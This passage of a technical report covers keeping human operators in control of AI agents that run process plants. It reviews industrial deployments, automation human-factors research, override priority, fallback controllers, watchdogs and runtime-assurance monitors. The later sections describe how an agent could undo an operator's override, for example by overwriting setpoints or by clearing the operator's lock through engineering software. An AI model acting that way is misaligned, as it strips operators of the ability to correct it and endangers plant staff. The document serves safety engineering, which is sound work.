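Narrow limits may force the agent to hand control back to the operator during an upset. For example, if the H₂S in the raw gas doubles, the unit may need more steam than the agent is allowed to supply. The trial should therefore include planned handovers while the plant is running steadily, before an upset forces one.

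### From one column to a whole unit

A plant can also widen an agent's authority by giving it more equipment to control. Yokogawa did this at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents now control an acid-gas removal unit like the one in the invented example. The company introduced them in three phases, each covering more sections of the unit, until the agents controlled its core process (Yokogawa, 2025). The agents use the same learning algorithm as the Yokkaichi controller.

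Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and assessed their reliability before connecting them to the plant's existing control system. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, adds that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and the agents' behavior at their operating limits. It also reports that the plant's interlocks stayed intact. Neither account gives the number of tests or describes any that the agents failed.

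Adding one section at a time makes a fault easier to trace, since the newest agent is the first one to check. However, agents that pass their own tests may still work badly together. For example, if one agent controls solvent and another controls steam, they could act in the wrong order. Each phase therefore needs tests of all the agents running together, including those the plant has already accepted.

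In the initial results at Fadhili, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the solvent) and about 5 per cent less power, with a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. Yokogawa announced these results in October 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under way. It did not say how many interventions remained or why operators made them. Fewer interventions could mean that the agents run the unit better, or that operators are less willing to interfere with them.

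### Agents for abnormal situations at Ruwais

Honeywell's project with the petrochemical company Borouge at Ruwais, in Abu Dhabi, is more ambitious, because the agents are meant to deal with abnormal situations. In January 2026, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that the companies had completed a proof of concept on a live plant. The results indicated "potential" for up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and up to 15 per cent lower operating costs. These are projections, and WAM did not specify which actions the agents took themselves and which they only recommended.

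Honeywell's Experion Cognition platform can act without an operator's approval. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) gives the example of an instrument whose reading has drifted but is still within its permitted range. The software can automatically replace the reading with a calculated value. The replacement does not itself move a valve, but every controller that uses the reading will then act on the calculated value. The software therefore influences control by choosing which value the controllers use, and a review that looked only for commands to valves could miss this.

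Honeywell lets plants introduce the platform in stages, starting with fixed rules for known situations and adding machine learning as they collect data. Colin Hams, who manages the product, told a users' conference that the plant's own experts verify every situation before it becomes available to operators, so the AI does not generate new responses during operation. This makes the responses easier to review, but the software can still apply an approved response in the wrong situation.

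In several pilots, the platform predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead, according to Honeywell (2026). That could be enough time for an operator to prevent an upset. The average does not show how many alarms the software failed to predict or how often it predicted one that never came, and a plant would need both figures before letting the software act on its predictions.

Honeywell planned to start selling Experion Cognition in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. Experion Operations Assistant, a related product that only supports operators' decisions, went on sale in March (Honeywell, 2026). In November, WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026) described the Ruwais project as progress towards an AI-driven control room and repeated the January figures, still as potential gains. Borouge had therefore not reported measured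 savings ten months after the proof of concept.

### What the companies have published

The evidence from the four deployments is uneven, and most of it comes from companies that sell or use the systems.

| Deployment | What moved from people to AI | Results | Published about overrides and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials | Setting two valves | 40% less steam than manual control; company figure | Operators asked to stop the AI; no count of stops |
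| Fadhili | Control of the core acid-gas process | 10–15% less steam and amine; initial company figures | Fewer manual interventions; no count or reasons |
| Borouge | Handling some abnormal situations; exact division unpublished | Projected gains only | No figures |
| Evonik | Finding an efficient operating point; operators still decide | About 6% less steam, measured; 9–18% projected | No count of rejected recommendations |

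None of these accounts describes a management-of-change review. The Yokkaichi account comes closest, because Yokogawa lists the checks made before closed-loop operation and makes clear that JSR, which owned the plant at the time, evaluated the AI system's safety. The companies may have carried out thorough reviews and kept them private, as companies usually do. But people at other plants cannot learn from these accounts who approved each stage, what would have stopped the trial, or whether anything nearly stopped it.

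A plant considering such a system should ask the supplier how many hours each version has run in closed-loop mode, what limits it ran within, and when and why operators stopped it. The reasons matter as much as the number of stops. If the Yokkaichi operators had stopped the AI five times out of nervousness, the controller might still have been safe, but stopping it because the liquid level was heading out of range would have meant there was a control problem during the 35 days.

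## Whether operators can notice a problem and act in time

Being able to stop an AI controller at any time, which reassured the staff at Yokkaichi, only helps if an operator notices the problem early enough. The time available is the *process safety time*, which runs from the start of a dangerous deviation to the hazardous event that follows if nobody intervenes. Within that time, the operator has to detect the deviation, diagnose its cause, decide what to do and do it, and the process then has to respond.

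### Twelve minutes on the acid-gas unit

Suppose the flow transmitter on the acid-gas unit's solvent line begins to read too high. The DCS closes the valve to bring the reading back to 200 m³/h, so the real flow drops while the screen still shows 200. With less solvent in the absorber, the H₂S in the treated gas starts at 2 ppm and rises by two-thirds of a ppm each minute. It reaches the 4 ppm alarm after 3 minutes and the 10 ppm trip after 12.

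The process safety time is slightly longer than 12 minutes, because it runs until dangerous gas enters the pipeline. But the plant counts the operator and the SIS as separate layers of protection, so the operator has to finish before the SIS acts. The table compares an operator who sets the flows by hand with one who supervises the agent. All the times are illustrative.

| Step | Operator sets the flows | Operator supervises the agent |
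|---|---|---|
| Detect the rise in H₂S | 2 min | 4 min |
| Diagnose the faulty transmitter | 2 min | 6 min |
| Decide what to do | 1 min | 1 min |
| Open the solvent valve by hand | 1 min | 1 min |
| Wait for the process to respond | 2 min | 2 min |
| **Total** | **8 min** | **14 min** |
| Margin within 12 minutes | 4 min | −2 min |

The operator who sets the flows checks the H₂S level every couple of minutes to see the effect of the last adjustment, and so notices the rise before the alarm. This operator also knows that nobody has changed the steam or the solvent, so the likely cause is an instrument fault or a change in the raw gas.

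The supervising operator is busy with two other units. The alarm sounds after 3 minutes, and the operator takes another minute to turn to the right screen. By then the agent has reacted to the same rise by adding steam, as it would if the raw gas contained more H₂S. The operator has to work out which changes on the screen come from the fault and which come from the agent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Abnormal Situation Management*, safety consultant Wheatley (2025) predicts that this will become harder as plants build AI into more parts of their control systems. This is his professional opinion, and he offers no measurements.

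After 12 minutes the SIS closes the export valve. The plant loses production, but nobody is hurt. The operator's layer has still failed, so a layers-of-protection calculation for this fault should give that layer no credit.

### Bainbridge's argument

The second column might be longer than the first because, as Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone actively controlling the process can do.

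Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong with the process, so it requires more skill than normal running, but the operator has had less practice (a later section covers how skills fade over months).

Even a highly skilled operator lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process when supervising rather than controlling it by hand. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. On the acid-gas unit, the supervising operator has 12 minutes in total to notice a problem and act on it. That operator has to act on very little information or spend most of the 12 minutes gathering more.

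Expecting operators to monitor more closely is unrealistic. According to Bainbridge, experiments on vigilance show that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault, as the DCS does when it keeps the solvent reading at 200.

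Checking the automation's decisions is harder still. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The problem is worse with an AI agent that learned its behaviour from data, because it has no written rules to check against.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and does not measure how many minutes supervision takes. She also reported evidence in favour of automation. In one set of studies, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do, overall control was better with an autopilot. An operator running three units may be closer to the pilot's situation, and the agent could free up time for the operator to deal with a fault elsewhere.

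### Experiments on taking over

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested what happens when people have to take over from a failed automated system. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a problem, and then made it fail. They measured *situation awareness*, knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Awareness varied greatly with how much control people had kept, and the researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on the task to passively receiving information.

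One experiment on navigation is weak evidence about a gas plant, but researchers have run many others. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation. Their term "lumberjack effect" compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. More automation should improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails.

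For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the measure always increased with more automation, −1 means it always decreased, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
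| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal running is the clearest result. The decline after a failure is weaker but statistically significant, and the workload result is borderline. The 1995 navigation experiment was among the stronger cases, with a correlation of −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure. These correlations measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far they moved. They support the idea that the supervising operator on the acid-gas unit will be slower, but they cannot show whether the delay is 30 seconds or 6 minutes.

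The researchers also separately analysed six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that helps choose or carry out an action. In this analysis, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. If this holds in plants, the risk begins before closed-loop mode, because an agent that recommends a steam flow is already choosing the action, even though the operator enters it. However, the results for individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak support for any design rule.

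Other results complicate the pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task at several levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. For this experiment, the meta-analysis gives a correlation of +0.60 between level of automation and situation awareness, and almost zero between level of automation and performance after a failure. People also reported more work with more automation.

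Partial automation may keep some of the benefits of full automation without slowing operators' responses as much. In a simulated flight task described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people tracked more accurately with partial or full automation than by hand. They responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found the target but the pilot kept control of the weapon. A plant could divide control of the acid-gas unit similarly, with the agent setting the steam and the operator setting the solvent.

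Most of these findings come from experiments on students. In the meta-analysis, only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and a fourth used Air Force staff who were new to the task. None gave participants advance training in how the automation fails, although earlier research had found that such training affects how people work with automation. A trained crew might therefore recover faster than these participants.

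### Licensed crews and AI advisers

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with experienced, licensed nuclear crews. The crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected changes in workload or in how crews handled failures.

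Wickens and his colleagues replied that this was not a fair test. The automation, a computerised procedure system, never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead, and a system that helps people manage plant faults might well improve their response. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The experimenters measured awareness by asking crews how important various readings were, not what the readings currently showed. Crews' ratings of how far the automation had taken them out of the loop did rise with more automation. Wickens and his colleagues were defending their own theory, but their point that the automation never failed is strong.

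The fault on the acid-gas unit falls between these two cases. The transmitter has failed and the agent is working as designed, but it is adding steam for the wrong reason. Jamieson and Skraaning's result suggests that more automation does not necessarily slow an experienced crew. It does not show how quickly the crew would realise that the automation was doing the wrong thing.

More recent studies have started to test AI advice in process control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compares two groups of participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Both have alarms and on-screen procedures, but one also has an AI panel that gives the cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm, and a short version of the procedure to follow. The panel is meant to help with detection and diagnosis, the two steps in which the supervising operator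 loses time. Participants still carry out the response themselves, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people take over from an AI agent.

Such tests are difficult to make realistic. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, researchers used a replica of a power-grid control room and looked for participants with substantial experience. Because of Covid restrictions, they tested one person at a time instead of a team, so there was no colleague who might spot a mistake. The NRC has tried to account for the differences between novices and experts by running three large experiments with novices and then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator.

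Tests with students or in simulators can give misleading estimates of how quickly operators would respond in an operating plant. Students may take longer than a real crew to find a faulty transmitter because they don't know the plant. Experienced crews in a simulator may be much quicker than they would be at 4 a.m. after six quiet months, because they expect something to go wrong.

### Automation bias

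An operator may also be slow because of *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with automation even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator with this bias sees that the solvent valve is much further closed than usual and still accepts the agent's explanation, whereas an inattentive operator does not look at the valve.

Suppose the agent's screen reads "H₂S in raw gas rising; steam increased". This is a complete and plausible explanation of the alarm, so the operator might decide that the valve's position sensor is wrong and wait for the steam to work. Another alarm would help an inattentive operator, but this operator has already responded to an alarm and drawn the wrong conclusion.

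Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the automation did not alert them. Omissions are hard to interpret because an operator who misses a fault may not have looked at the reading, or may have looked and taken the lack of an alarm as proof that nothing was wrong. Recording where operators look and what they click could help show which happened. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether data on operators' behaviour can predict correct responses to alarms.

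A plant can reduce the bias by showing the readings before the agent's explanation, so that the operator can form a view first. It can also give operators wrong advice during simulator training. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the real computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

Too little trust also causes errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together by correcting wrong outputs while leaving good ones alone. An operator who cancelled every unfamiliar move by the agent would catch its errors but also undo many of its correct decisions.

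### Recovering the lost minutes

The supervising operator on the acid-gas unit loses most time detecting and diagnosing problems, so design changes should start there. These are illustrative estimates of how much time three changes might save.

| Change | Step it shortens | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm when the solvent valve closes further than the flow reading can explain | Detect | 2 min |
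| A second flow transmitter on the solvent line | Diagnose | 2 min |
| A display of the agent's recent moves and the readings that prompted them | Diagnose | 1 min |

Together they cut the total from 14 minutes to 9. The valve alarm, which follows Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should watch for unusual movements, would sound after 1 minute instead of 3. Lowering the H₂S alarm to 3 ppm would be cheaper but save only 1.5 minutes, and the alarm would sound for every routine disturbance of 1 ppm.

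The display is the least certain of the three. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed experiments on one prominent method of showing people what an automated agent is doing and why. Only some found better task performance. One found small improvements in situation awareness, and another found none. The agents were mostly military decision aids, so a plant should time its own operators with and without the display before counting on the extra minute. Hiding the automation also has risks. The paper cites Boeing's MCAS, which its developers designed to work without pilots noticing it.

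Changing the order of the steps could save more time than any display. Suppose the operators have learned to respond to the original 4 ppm alarm by reducing the flow of raw gas before they look for the cause. The supervising operator notices the alarm at 4 minutes and has reduced the flow by 5, when the H₂S is at 5.3 ppm. If this halves the rate of increase to one-third of a ppm a minute, the H₂S will not reach 10 ppm for another:

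(10 − 5.33) / 0.333 ≈ 14 minutes

The safety instrumented system (SIS) would then act at 19 minutes instead of 12. Diagnosis, decision, action and the process response take another 10 minutes, so the operator finishes at 15 minutes, before the SIS acts. The plant loses some production each time, even when the alarm is false.

Bainbridge recommended this kind of well-practised response for buying time, provided that operators rehearse it often on a realistic simulator. She thought failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and she preferred automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. She also suggested letting operators briefly control the process by hand in every shift. Some operators might welcome this. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

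### What an early warning is worth

A plant can also give operators more time by warning them before the alarm. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant does this by predicting disturbances, and TotalEnergies has tested it on the delayed coking unit of its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Power fluctuations there disrupted the steam supply. When the steam pressure dipped, a compressor could trip and shut the unit down, and operators had little time to cut off less important users of steam.

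Honeywell (2025) announced that the assistant had forecast five potential events, an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. According to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), the target was 10 to 15 minutes. Operators used the warnings to shed non-critical loads and keep the compressor running. The project team thought 15 to 25 minutes would be more useful.

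Later reports differ on how much warning the models give. Thomas Klein, a TotalEnergies engineer, told a Honeywell users' conference that the models predicted pressure dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before and that operators had acted on at least two alerts (Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026)). Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilot projects at Chevron and TotalEnergies.

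Even 5 minutes' warning could be enough on the acid-gas unit. If the supervising operator were warned 5 minutes before the H₂S alarm, and every other step took as long as before, the total would drop from 14 minutes to 9. But the alarm sounds 3 minutes after the fault begins, so the warning would have to come 2 minutes before the fault. This is possible if something measurable happens first, such as a power fluctuation that later disturbs the steam. The software could not predict a transmitter failure that has no earlier sign.

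The average lead time also doesn't show how late the worst warnings came. Five warnings that came 20, 18, 14, 6 and 2 minutes early would average 12 minutes, but the last would be of little use to an operator who needed an extra 5 minutes.

As with Experion Cognition, the published averages leave out missed events and false alarms. Even if the software predicted all five events, that is a small sample. A system that catches only 55 per cent of events has a 5 per cent chance of catching five in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the true miss rate could be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

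False alarms could cancel the benefit of software that predicts disturbances. Suppose a unit has ten disturbances a year, and the software predicts all of them but also gives one false warning a week. Then 52 of its 62 warnings a year would be false. Operators would soon learn to check each warning before acting, and if checking took 5 minutes, a 5-minute warning would save no time.

Klein reported that accuracy "increased by 85%", which could mean that it rose to 85 per cent or by 85 per cent. Neither reading separates missed events from false alarms. He acknowledged that TotalEnergies did not keep one of the pilot's models, which predicted when to switch coke drums with 75 per cent accuracy, because switching also depended on conditions the model did not cover. He thought AI had a place at the coker's control desk but that it was "not plug-and-play and needs support".

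When an alarm sounds, a related Honeywell tool helps operators diagnose it by showing what happened in similar cases and which response worked. TotalEnergies has set it up for more than 300 tags, the labels that identify points in the control system, and the company's own experts checked the guidance. Klein said the tool was most valuable to less experienced operators. They are also the least able to recognise when an alarm has a different cause from the earlier cases, so the plant should test them on cases where the usual response is wrong.

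### When a supervisor counts as a protection layer

In a hazard review, companies can count an operator's response as a safeguard against an accident, but they usually set conditions for doing so. Even when a response meets all the conditions, companies rarely assume that it fails less than one time in ten. The table applies these conditions to the supervising operator and the faulty solvent transmitter.

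| Usual condition | Does the supervisor meet it? |
|---|---|
| The alarm does not depend on the equipment that failed | Yes, because the H₂S analyser is separate from the flow transmitter; no, if the fault is in the analyser that the agent also uses |
| The alarm leads to one clear, written response | Not for the H₂S alarm as it stands, since it has several possible causes; yes, if the written response is to reduce the raw gas first |
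| Someone is always present and free to respond | Doubtful with one operator for three units |
| There is enough time for the whole response | Not at 14 minutes; yes at 9 |
| Operators practise the response and the plant tests it | Only if the drills start with the agent in control |

A supervisor can meet these conditions for a particular alarm with a particular response, but not through general supervision of the agent, which has no alarm, set response or time limit. A hazard review that lists "operator monitors AI" as a safeguard should therefore give it no credit. Gaube and her colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Wheatley thinks regulators are unlikely to remove people as a layer of protection soon, so plants will probably keep claiming credit for them.

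The plant can check its claim with drills. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators fail no more than one time in ten, it needs 29 drills in a row without a failure (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Ten operators doing three drills each would be enough. The drills should begin without warning after several uneventful hours, and some should take place at night. The plant should count how many drills finish within 12 minutes rather than rely on the average time. If six drills out of 30 took longer than 12 minutes, the operators would be failing one time in five, even if the average were 9 minutes. The plant should then give their response no credit and have the DCS reduce the raw gas automatically when the alarm sounds.

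## Overrides, limits and fallback control

An operator who notices a problem in time can still fail to stop the agent, because the operator's commands and the agent's setpoints go through the same control system. Engineers decide in advance whose commands that system accepts and which controller takes over when the agent is removed.

### From the operator's command to the valve

Suppose the acid-gas agent has its full range and is holding the steam at 22.5 tonnes an hour. A colleague upstream phones to say that H₂S in the raw gas is about to rise. The agent has no access to that call, so the operator takes over the steam flow and sets it to 26 tonnes an hour.

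Control systems decide which command to accept by ranking the command sources. Rockwell Automation's *Process Command Source (PCMDSRC)* lists nine sources for the company's process controllers. Hard-wired logic outside the function ranks highest and the operator lowest, below maintenance staff, external systems and the controller's own program. An AI agent on a separate server would probably connect as an external system, and so outrank the operator. The command that releases external control comes from the external side, so engineers would have to connect it to a button on the operator's screen before the operator could use it. External control is off by default, so reviewers of a proposed change can check whether it would be enabled.

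If the agent's setpoints arrive through the controller's program, an engineer can lock control to the program, which prevents the operator from taking over. This may suit an automatic sequence that would be dangerous to interrupt, but it would leave the operator unable to override the agent. The operator can also lock control of the device. While that lock is on, the program cannot take control back, and by default neither can an external system.

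The operator also needs proof that the override worked. The screen should show the command source that the controller reports, because a lit button shows only that someone pressed it. It should also show how the valve responded. Some valve positioners report the actual stem position, as ManualsLib's *Parameter description* explains for one model. If the valve has stuck, the screen could correctly show the operator in command and a setpoint of 26 while the steam stays at 22.5. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a 2024 specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, that emphasises both transfer of control and the ability to observe the system.

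An agent can also undo an override. If the operator enters a setpoint of 26 without taking control, the agent will overwrite it with its own value within a minute. In *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a thread on a user forum for Emerson's control systems, one contributor warns that two sources writing to the same setpoint can cause unexpected behaviour. The operator's lock prevents this, but according to Rockwell Automation's *PMTR active command source*, selecting the program as the source in the engineering software removes the lock. The agent should therefore have no access to that software.

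Locking the steam alone may not be enough. With 26 tonnes of steam, the H₂S in the treated gas might fall to 1.5 ppm. The agent's target is 3.5 ppm, so it could cut the solvent flow, cancelling the extra protection the operator had just added. A single override should remove both the steam and solvent flows from the agent's control.

### Taking over without a jump

Operators cannot always set the flows themselves, so the plant might add a conventional controller as a fallback. In this example it adjusts the steam to hold the temperature at the top of the regenerator, using the first two terms of the PID formula:

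steam = Kp × e + I

Here e is the temperature error and I is the integral term, which accumulates past errors. Suppose the agent has set the steam flow to 25.5 tonnes an hour, the temperature is 2 °C below target and Kp is 0.5 tonnes an hour per degree. If the integral term is still 22 from the last time the controller ran, its output will be 0.5 × 2 + 22 = 23 tonnes an hour. The steam flow will drop by 2.5 tonnes an hour when the controller takes over, although the regenerator is already too cold.

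*Bumpless transfer* avoids this by calculating I from the current output. The controller sets I to 25.5 − 1 = 24.5, so its first output is the 25.5 tonnes already flowing, and it corrects from there. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes this calculation.

A controller that keeps calculating while something else runs the plant is prone to *windup*. *Anti-windup and bumpless-transfer schemes* (Edwards and Postlethwaite, 1998) traces the problem to controllers that reach their output limits or share the plant with other modes of control. Suppose the temperature stays 2 °C below target, and this error adds 0.05 tonnes an hour to the controller's integral term, I, every minute. After three hours on standby, the controller has accumulated 9 tonnes an hour of correction that never reached the valve. On taking over, it would set the steam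 flow far higher than the unit needs. Even if the temperature then stayed 2 °C above target, removing the excess would take another three hours.

The usual remedy is *tracking mode*. As MathWorks explains, the standby controller receives the signal actually going to the plant and keeps adjusting its integral term so that its own output matches. *Development of Anti-windup PI Control and Bumpless Control Transfer Methodology* applies the same approach to the system that feeds water to a nuclear plant's steam generators.

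A fallback controller can take over smoothly and still hold the plant at the wrong operating point. Brian Hrankowsky, whose question prompted *what is the definition of pid bumpless transfer*, found that "bumpless transfer" had two meanings at his plants. In the more common one, switching to automatic also changes the setpoint to match the current measurement. If the regenerator on the acid-gas unit were 2 °C too cold at the takeover, that low temperature would become the fallback controller's new setpoint. Engineers should have the controller return gradually to the original setpoint after the takeover.

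### Interventions short of a full override

Operators often need a smaller intervention than removing the agent. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes six levels of intervention, ordered by the mental effort they take. The examples in the right-hand column apply these levels to the gas plant.

| Level | Intervention | On the acid-gas unit |
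|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the system, or reject one output | Pause the agent for 20 minutes while a technician calibrates the analyser |
| 2 | Take over detailed control, or correct one decision | Set the steam by hand until the raw gas settles |
| 3 | Temporarily change data, thresholds or rules | Lower the agent's H₂S target from 3.5 ppm to 2.5 for one shift |
| 4 | Make a temporary change to learn its effect | Try a target of 3 ppm for an hour and measure the steam |
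| 5 | Set a temporary change for a later period | Schedule a lower target for tomorrow's new gas supply |
| 6 | Change several linked processes, allowing for side effects | Lower the target and cut steam use on another unit to make up for it |

Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. His examples come mainly from cars, smart homes and warehouses, and he knows of no interface that offers all six. The order is still useful for a control room. An operator with only minutes to act can realistically use the first two levels, so those controls should be the quickest to reach.

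All six are temporary, and the system resumes afterwards. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking system because it brakes when cars merge ahead of them, then forget to switch it back on. A timed pause would solve this by restoring the system automatically. In a plant, however, a timer could return control to the agent in the middle of an upset. The approval for closed-loop mode could therefore let the operator restore the agent after a routine pause, but not after a takeover for safety reasons.

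Herrmann calls a permanent change of target "reconfiguration", and on the gas plant it would need a change request. Operators who lower the H₂S target every night are in effect running the unit to a different specification. Herrmann recommends recording interventions and the reasons for them, which would let staff notice such a pattern.

### Bounds on values and rates

The DCS should enforce the agent's limits, because a faulty agent might not apply limits set in its own software. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar arrangement on the cooling plants of two large facilities. Their AI system chose equipment settings every five minutes. The building's control system checked these settings, could modify them, and could switch back to its usual rule-based controller. The plants used about 9 per cent less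 energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other under the AI system than under the rule-based controller.

Luo and his colleagues could guarantee limits on the AI system's actions but not on the state of the plant, such as a water temperature, because the state limits depended on the system's predictions being correct. Similarly, the gas plant's DCS can keep the agent's steam request from falling below 22 tonnes, but this does not ensure that the treated gas stays below 4 ppm. The cooling plants could also tolerate small violations, which a plant handling poisonous gas often cannot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

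A limit on the rate of change has to apply per minute, not per command. If the DCS allows a change of 0.1 tonnes an hour per command, an agent that sends one command a minute needs 40 minutes to go from 26 tonnes an hour to 22, but a faulty agent that sends ten commands a second gets there in four seconds. The operator needs a separate, looser limit, because at 0.1 tonnes an hour per minute, the operator who wanted to go from 22.5 tonnes an hour to 26 would have to wait 35 minutes.

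### Watchdogs and stale data

A *watchdog* is a timer that removes the agent when its signal stops. According to the forum thread, Emerson's DeltaV system can change a loop's mode if the remote setpoint has not changed within a specified time. This test would remove an agent that had rightly kept the steam at 24 tonnes for an hour. A manual reproduced by ManualsOnline describes a different test, in which the outside computer must keep writing a value marked as good, even if the value hasn't changed. This test would accept an agent that had crashed while its communications software kept sending 24. A watchdog can avoid both mistakes by checking a counter that increases each time the agent completes a calculation.

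The counter does not detect stale data. If the link from the H₂S analyser freezes at 2 ppm, the agent keeps calculating, the counter keeps increasing and every setpoint is based on an old reading. The agent should send the time of the oldest reading it used, so that the DCS can reject the setpoint if that reading is more than, say, three minutes old. A frozen analyser may put a new time on an old value, which would pass this check. To catch that, the DCS can compare the reading with one from the SIS's separate analyser and raise an alarm if a normally noisy measurement stops varying.

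Engineers must also decide what happens when the signal comes back. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* include an option to keep the fallback in place until someone resets it. Without this option, an unreliable network could repeatedly switch control of the steam between the agent and the fallback.

### Protection outside the control system

The SIS should send its readings to the agent but accept no input from it, including trip settings and bypasses. This separation can fail if engineers configure the DCS and the SIS from the same workstation and the agent has an account there. The SIS also protects only against the hazards it was designed for. On the acid-gas unit, it closes the export valve when H₂S is high, but it would not stop the agent from overheating the reboiler.

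A hard-wired emergency stop works even if the DCS, the network and the agent have all failed, because its wires run directly to the equipment that shuts off the steam. Designers usually arrange the circuit so that a broken wire also causes a shutdown. The button must shut off the steam, because stopping only the solvent pump would leave steam heating the solvent in the reboiler. Resetting the button must not restart the steam at the agent's last setpoint, so the valve should stay closed and the agent disconnected until the operator restarts the unit.

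Herrmann observes that people avoid emergency stops because the interruption is costly and the restart is slow. An operator who has no milder way to remove the agent may therefore wait too long to use one.

### Handing over while recovery is possible

*Runtime assurance* monitors the plant's state and takes control from the agent while there is still time to recover, whereas fixed bounds stay the same whether the plant is steady or close to an accident. One common design, the *Simplex architecture*, combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

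The verified controller does not have to perform the task as well as the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates *capability* from *authority*: the learned controller can propose any action, but its proposals reach the equipment only while the monitor allows them.

A state is *recoverable* if the verified controller, starting from that state, can keep the plant within its safe limits. The monitor has to switch to this controller if the plant could reach an unrecoverable state before the next check.

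Consider a solvent tank with a cross-section of 10 m² and a maximum safe level of 4 m. All the numbers are illustrative. An agent controls the inlet valve, which can admit up to 2 m³ a minute and so raise the level by 0.2 m a minute if nothing leaves the tank. The monitor checks the level once a minute. The verified controller simply closes the valve, which takes two minutes. The flow falls steadily to zero during that time, so on average it is half the full flow. The monitor switches when:

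h + r × Δ + r × T/2 + m ≥ 4

Here h is the measured level, r is the fastest possible rise (0.2 m a minute), Δ is the time between checks (1 minute), T is the valve's closing time (2 minutes) and m is the largest expected measurement error (0.05 m). The three terms after h add up to 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45 m, so the monitor takes over at 3.55 m.

This protection prevents the agent from using the top 45 cm of the tank, or 11 per cent of the usable volume. Most of the time the valve will be only partly open and the agent could have used that space safely, but the takeover level has to allow for the agent opening the valve fully at any moment. A tighter limit on the inlet flow would let the agent use more of the tank. If the DCS limited the flow to 1 m³ a minute, for example, the takeover level would rise to 3.75 m.

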